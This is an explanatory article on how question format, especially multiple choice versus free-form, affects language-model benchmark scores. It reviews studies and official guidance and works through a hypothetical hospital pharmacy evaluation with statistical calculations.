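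Gemini 3 had the lowest accuracy on the yes/no and multiple-choice questions and the highest quality rating on the open-ended ones, but the differences are small. On multiple choice, Gemini 3 got 184 of 210 answers right and the leader, Kimi K1.5, got 202. Each chatbot answered the same 30 questions seven times, so that gap is equivalent to fewer than three questions. Gemini 3's quality rating was 96.5%, and Grok's was 96.4%. Al-waqeerah and colleagues sensibly report accuracy and quality as separate outcomes.

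### Using multiple choice to rank models

Someone who only wants to know which model is better may not care that multiple-choice scores are too high. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiple choice can compare models well and much faster. They turned GSM8K into multiple-choice questions, using wrong answers from 60 models as distractors, and read each model's choice from its probabilities. Testing one model took 13 minutes, compared with 7 hours for the free-form version. Changing the distractors or the order of the options typically moved scores by only about one point.

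Multiple-choice and free-form scores had an average correlation of 0.86 when the wrong options were models' own mistakes, but only 0.71 when they were random numbers near the correct answer.

A correlation of 0.86 is less useful than it sounds for choosing between two good models. Half of the 60 models scored 28% or less on the multiple-choice version, where guessing gives 25%, and including many very weak models tends to raise the correlation. If the scatter around the trend is the same everywhere, the correlation would fall to about 0.49 among models whose free-form scores vary only a third as much.

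The multiple-choice version also didn't let the models write out their working. Llama 3 8B scored 36% on it and Gemma 7B scored 33%, but they scored 77% and 67% in Song and colleagues' test, where they could work through the problem before choosing. The two studies used different distractors and numbers of options, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The multiple-choice version saves time mostly by leaving out the working. Chandak and colleagues found that this saving disappears when models write out their reasoning in both formats.

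In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found a relatively low correlation between models' multiple-choice answers and their long free-form answers to the same questions. The correlation can be low even if overall scores match, because a model may succeed on different questions in each format.

Model rankings have changed between formats in several direct comparisons, including those on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and medical exam questions. Multiple choice is therefore reasonable for separating models that are far apart, but risky for choosing between close competitors. It can also help track one model over time. Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training* proposes multiple-choice tests as a rough sign of whether training is going as expected. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to questions with short,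 unique answers.

### Questions about the day's news

In the news study, chatbots scored higher with options even though they could look up the answers. On April 6, 2026, six chatbots answered questions about that day's BBC reporting in six languages, first with five options and then without any. They could search the web both times. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers, so inconsistent grading can't explain the drop. The chatbots' ranking was the same in both formats.

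Blind guessing among five options would raise 71% to about 77%, which leaves about 10 of the 16 points unexplained. In a separate test with web search switched off, chatbots given options still got 51% to 61% of questions right, although the events had happened after their training. They must often have been able to work out which option was most plausible, which may explain the other 10 points.

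With search on, the chatbots correctly answered about 55% of the questions they had missed in free form once they were given the options. This is close to their success rate without search, as we would expect if they chose the most plausible option whenever a search failed. The match may be partly coincidence, since the questions on which searches fail are probably harder than average. The chatbots could also have searched better because the options gave them names and figures to look for.

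### Which models gain most from options

Studies disagree about which models benefit most from answer options. Cocchieri and colleagues found that large models did better with options and small ones did better without them. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the answer options of several questions, the scores of weak models fell most. Raman and colleagues found no link between the size of reasoning models and how much they benefited from options.

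Cocchieri and colleagues mainly tested whether a model gives the same answer when the form of a question changes. They used seven versions of each question: the original, a free-form version, and five that changed the options or the instructions. For example, one replaced the letters with Roman numerals and another asked for the three wrong options. Three large models scored 87% to 91% on the original questions and 83% to 86% in free form. Three small medical models scored 63% to 65% on the original questions and 70% to 72% in free form.

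GPT-5 mini averaged 84% across the seven versions but answered 58% of questions correctly in all seven. MedGemma 4B averaged 52% and answered 3% correctly in all seven. A model can't score higher on this second measure than it does on its worst version. GPT-5 mini scored 64% when "none of the provided options" replaced the correct answer, so that version accounts for most of its fall from 84% to 58%.

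The apparent effect of model size may be an effect of reasoning. Four of Cocchieri's five large models were reasoning models, and none of the six small ones were. In Raman and colleagues' tests, reasoning models gained from the options regardless of model size. Eltahir and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, which may have given their strong models less opportunity to exploit the options.

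Answer pooling also measures only part of the help that the options give, since a model can still gain by checking each option against the question. Strong models may gain mostly by checking options, and weak models mostly by eliminating them.

Grading could explain why the small models seemed to do better without options. Cocchieri's first grader matched free-form answers to the original options, so it could count a vague answer as correct. At most 10% of answers on any dataset matched none of the options, which is surprisingly few for models that weren't given them. People who checked 300 of the matches agreed with 95.5% of them, but a grader without the options might still have rejected some of those answers. Small models can also lose points on multiple choice by not answering in the required format, as Llama 3.2 1B probably did.

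The same results can support opposite conclusions, depending on how one measures the benefit. The free-form scores in the table are estimates, calculated by subtracting each chatbot's drop on April 6 from its average multiple-choice score over the news study's main two weeks. The last column is the drop divided by the share of questions missed in free form.

| Model | With options | Without options (estimated) | Format gap (points) | Left after blind guessing (points) | Missed questions rescued by options |
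|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 47% | 22 | 11 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 82% | 13 | 9 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 83% | 11 | 8 | 64% |

GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six, gained the most points from the options, but about half of that gain could come from blind guessing. The two stronger models gained fewer points because they had missed fewer free-form questions, but they answered a larger share of those correctly once they had the options. The gap in points shows how far a multiple-choice score overstates free-form accuracy, but that share is a better guide to how well a model uses the options.

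## Designing an evaluation for a particular use

A hospital, a law firm and a model developer can each draw a different conclusion from the same benchmark score. Whether the score supports a conclusion depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures the ability it is said to measure. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that claims about AI systems often go beyond what the test measured. For example, people may describe accuracy on maths problems as "mathematical reasoning". Similarly, they may assume that a model that scores 82% on a multiple-choice medical exam would correctly answer 82% of doctors' questions.

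### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then recorded what ability each benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used, how it scored answers and what its makers concluded.

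Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16% reported uncertainty or a statistical test.

Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40% of the benchmarks, and 18.5% used nothing else. They are therefore less dominant in new academic benchmarks than in some companies' announcements, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, where they made up two thirds of the tasks. But 81% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, so at least 41% did so without containing any multiple-choice questions, even though exact match can reject correct paraphrases.

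These percentages are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies each one to a multiple-choice medical test:

| Recommendation | For a multiple-choice medical test |
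|---|---|
| Define the ability | State whether the test is about recognising answers or producing them |
| Measure only that ability | Check how well models do from the options alone |
| Use representative questions | Compare the questions with those that doctors or patients ask |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name the original exam and the people it was for |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | Keep some questions unpublished |
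| Compare models statistically | Report margins of error |
| Analyse errors | Read the questions that a model gets right only with options |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the score should predict performance in the intended use |

They don't recommend one format for every test, but they advise benchmark makers to discuss the trade-offs of the one they chose.

Another way to check construct validity is to compare a benchmark with other tests. Its scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same ability, but not with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this method to 56 benchmarks. But the method can't detect scores that are uniformly too high. If answer options added 20 points to every model's score, the correlations wouldn't change.

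### Official guidance on question format

The most direct advice on format comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside organisations that test AI models. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide doesn't advise against multiple choice in general, but it says that when a benchmark measures an ability directly, evaluators should consider "whether the item format reflects intended use cases". It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score over the ones they care about.

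The network built on a NIST draft from January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Its intended readers include organisations that use AI and those that develop it.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary framework for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. Its safety chapter concerns models that could pose risks to society as a whole. The section on testing lists question-and-answer sets as one possible method, alongside simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, but doesn't prescribe a question format. It also calls for "open-ended testing", which here means exploring a model for unexpected behaviour, not necessarily asking free-form questions.

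The code's requirement of external validity is more relevant to format. It means that test results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can help show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. One difference for a multiple-choice test is that users rarely supply a list of answers.

Question format could also affect which models get a full risk assessment. The code lets developers treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if, among other conditions, its scores on quick benchmarks are at most negligibly higher. If models guess blindly among four options when they don't know the answer, a 4-point lead in free-form accuracy shrinks to 3 points on a multiple-choice test, which makes it easier to dismiss as negligible.

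### A hospital that wants drafted answers

The International Network's guide covers existing tests but not how to build new ones. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is for organisations that want to design their own assessments, and it applies to many kinds of AI. A made-up example shows what designing an assessment for a language model could involve.

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists answer questions from its doctors and nurses, and the hospital wants a language model to draft the answers. A pharmacist will read every draft before sending it. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that information about American patients generally can't leave the hospital's control, so the hospital may have to choose among small models that it can run itself. Multiple-choice scores tend to overstate what these small models can do.

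The hospital should start by writing down the claim that the score has to support. The claim should be more specific than "the model knows medicine". For example, the hospital might claim that pharmacists could send at least 85% of drafts without changing their substance, and that fewer than 1% would contain an error that could seriously harm a patient.

This claim also helps determine how many questions the hospital needs. If none of n drafts contains a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 400 drafts, that is 0.75%, just low enough to support the claim. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 drafts without a serious error.

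The hospital should draw questions at random from the past year's requests, after removing anything that identifies a patient. It should keep the original wording, without expanding abbreviations or filling in missing details. If it asked staff to suggest questions instead, they would probably choose unusually interesting or tidy ones.

The mix of questions can decide whether a model passes. Suppose 80% of real requests are routine and 20% are complicated, and a model correctly answers 95% of the routine ones and 50% of the complicated ones. Its accuracy on real requests is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%, just above the hospital's threshold. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would score 72.5% and fail. The hospital can still include extra complicated questions to study them more closely, as long as it gives them less weight in the overall score.

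A clinician might ask which antibiotic to give a woman with a bladder infection who is allergic to penicillin. Nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim and fosfomycin can all be reasonable, depending on the patient and local guidelines. Two pharmacists should list every acceptable answer and its conditions before seeing any model's response. They could also narrow the question to the hospital guideline's first choice, but only if that is what clinicians usually want to know.

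A multiple-choice version that offered nitrofurantoin, amoxicillin, co-amoxiclav and pivmecillinam would be far easier, because the last three are all penicillins. A model could rule them out and find the answer without knowing how to treat a bladder infection.

**Asking for more information.** The request also leaves out the patient's kidney function, and nitrofurantoin is unsuitable if her kidneys work poorly. A good draft might ask about this or explain how it affects the choice. The test should therefore let models ask for details or decline to answer, and supply the missing detail when a model asks for it. Here are possible results for two models on 100 questions:

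| Final result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80 | 74 |
| Wrong answer | 20 | 6 |
| No answer | 0 | 20 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B may be more useful. If each right draft saves a pharmacist 6 minutes, each wrong one wastes 10 and unanswered questions make no difference, Model A saves 280 minutes and Model B saves 384. Pharmacists would also have fewer errors to catch with Model B. The hospital should check how many of the 20 unanswered questions the model could reasonably have answered, because a model could avoid all mistakes by declining every question.

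A language model can grade short answers by comparing each draft with the pharmacists' list. Pharmacists should grade longer drafts, without knowing which model wrote them, and count dangerous errors separately. The International Network advises evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The hospital should do this for every model it compares, because a grader may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

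**The private set.** The hospital will probably adjust its instructions to the model during testing, so it needs separate questions for the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of questions for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test, plus a handful for early exploration. With 500 questions, that leaves only 100 to 150 for the final test, where a score of 80% would have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. The guide says the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage, so this hospital could reasonably use 100 for adjustments and keep 400 for the final test, which gives a margin of about 4 points.

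When a hospital compares many models, the best score also overstates that model's true accuracy on average. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score on 400 questions could be about 3 points too high by luck alone. The bias is smaller if the models tend to get the same questions right. The hospital should therefore test the model it chooses on new questions.

The hospital should also keep the test questions away from model developers, who might train on them. A new NIST programme likewise tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If the hospital uses a model hosted on a company's servers, it should record the exact version and repeat the test regularly, because providers can update models without notice.

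Even a model that passes may not help busy clinicians in practice, so the hospital should then run a small trial with real users.

### When to keep the options

Some jobs consist of choosing from a list. If a hospital wants a model to send each incoming question to one of twelve departments, the test should show the model all twelve, because removing the list or cutting it to four would make the test less realistic. The test should also reflect how often each department is the right choice. If 60% of questions belong to the pharmacy, a model that always picks the pharmacy scores 60%, while random guessing would score about 8%.

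Multiple choice also suits quick checks during training, when a developer may want to test hundreds of intermediate versions of a model. Developers should still run a free-form test from time to time, because a model can get better at using the options without getting better at producing answers.

### Reporting both formats

A hospital that has free-form results may still want to give the model the same questions in multiple-choice form, to find out why it fails. If the model usually recognises the right answer but can't produce it, giving it access to the hospital's guidelines may help.

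Suppose the hospital writes four options for each of its 400 questions and tests one model in both formats. For simplicity, count every response as either right or wrong:

| Result | Questions | Contribution to the gap | Contribution to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| Right only with options | 130 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Right only without options | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong in both formats | 60 | 0 | −0.25 |

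The model scores 320/400 = 80% with options and 210/400 = 52.5% without. If b is the number of questions it gets right only with options, c the number it gets right only without them, and n the total, the format gap is

(b − c)/n = (130 − 20)/400 = 27.5 percentage points.

Because both scores come from the same questions, the uncertainty depends on how often the two results differ. The standard error is

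SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(150 − 110²/400)/400 ≈ 2.74 points.

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 22 to 33 points. If the hospital treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the interval would be slightly too wide, at 21 to 34 points.

The last column does the same for E, the part of the gap that blind guessing can't explain. Each question contributes x − 1/k − y(k − 1)/k, where x is 1 if the model is right with options and 0 if not, and y is the same for the question without options. The average is 15.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points (the standard deviation of the contributions divided by √n) and an interval of about 11 to 20. The hospital can be confident that the options raise this model's score by more than blind guessing would.

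A useful report would look like this:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with options | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| Accuracy without options | 52.5% | 48% to 57% |
| Format gap | 27.5 points | 22 to 33 points |
| E | 15.6 points | 11 to 20 points |

The hospital should base its decision on the 52.5%, which is far below the 85% it needs. The multiple-choice score would have made the model look almost good enough.

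These intervals account only for chance in which questions ended up in the test. They leave out grading errors and unclear questions, so pharmacists should read a sample of the 130 questions that the model got right only with options. The intervals also assume that the questions are independent. If several concern the same patient, the hospital should group them when it calculates the standard error. A more detailed statistical model can also help. When NIST analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, it found that such a model often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

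### Judging whole projects

An evaluator can also give the model a complete job instead of separate questions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work and a finished version by a human professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and some projects took more than 100. To keep the projects out of training data, the researchers published only 10 and test models on the other 230.

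Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work, comparing it with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or about six of the 230 projects. Models have become much more capable since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing.

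The Remote Labor Index comes much closer than an exam to measuring whether a model can do paid work, but it still simplifies the job. It excludes projects that required talking to a client, and every brief contains enough information to finish the work, which makes the projects more like written medical cases than conversations with patients. The score also counts a $50 job as much as a $10,000 one, so a model that completed 40% of the projects wouldn't necessarily earn 40% of the money.

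This realism is expensive. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for each of 550 past projects, or about $22,500 in total, and discarded more than half of the projects. They also needed people to grade the results, because automatic graders couldn't inspect such varied work. Detailed rubrics often failed too, since a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because almost all the work they graded was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. If they each accepted a random 41.3%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again on work from stronger models would be more informative.

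A test of whole projects also makes it harder to tell why a model failed. If a client would reject a building plan, the model may have misread the brief, miscalculated or struggled with the software. The evaluators' written explanations help, but separating these causes requires smaller tests that change one thing at a time.

The hospital could use its 400 questions to narrow down the candidate models, then have the best one draft replies to a few dozen new requests and ask pharmacists to compare the drafts with their colleagues' replies. If the drafts were worse, the model's results on individual questions could help show whether it lacked knowledge, failed to ask for missing details or explained a correct answer badly.
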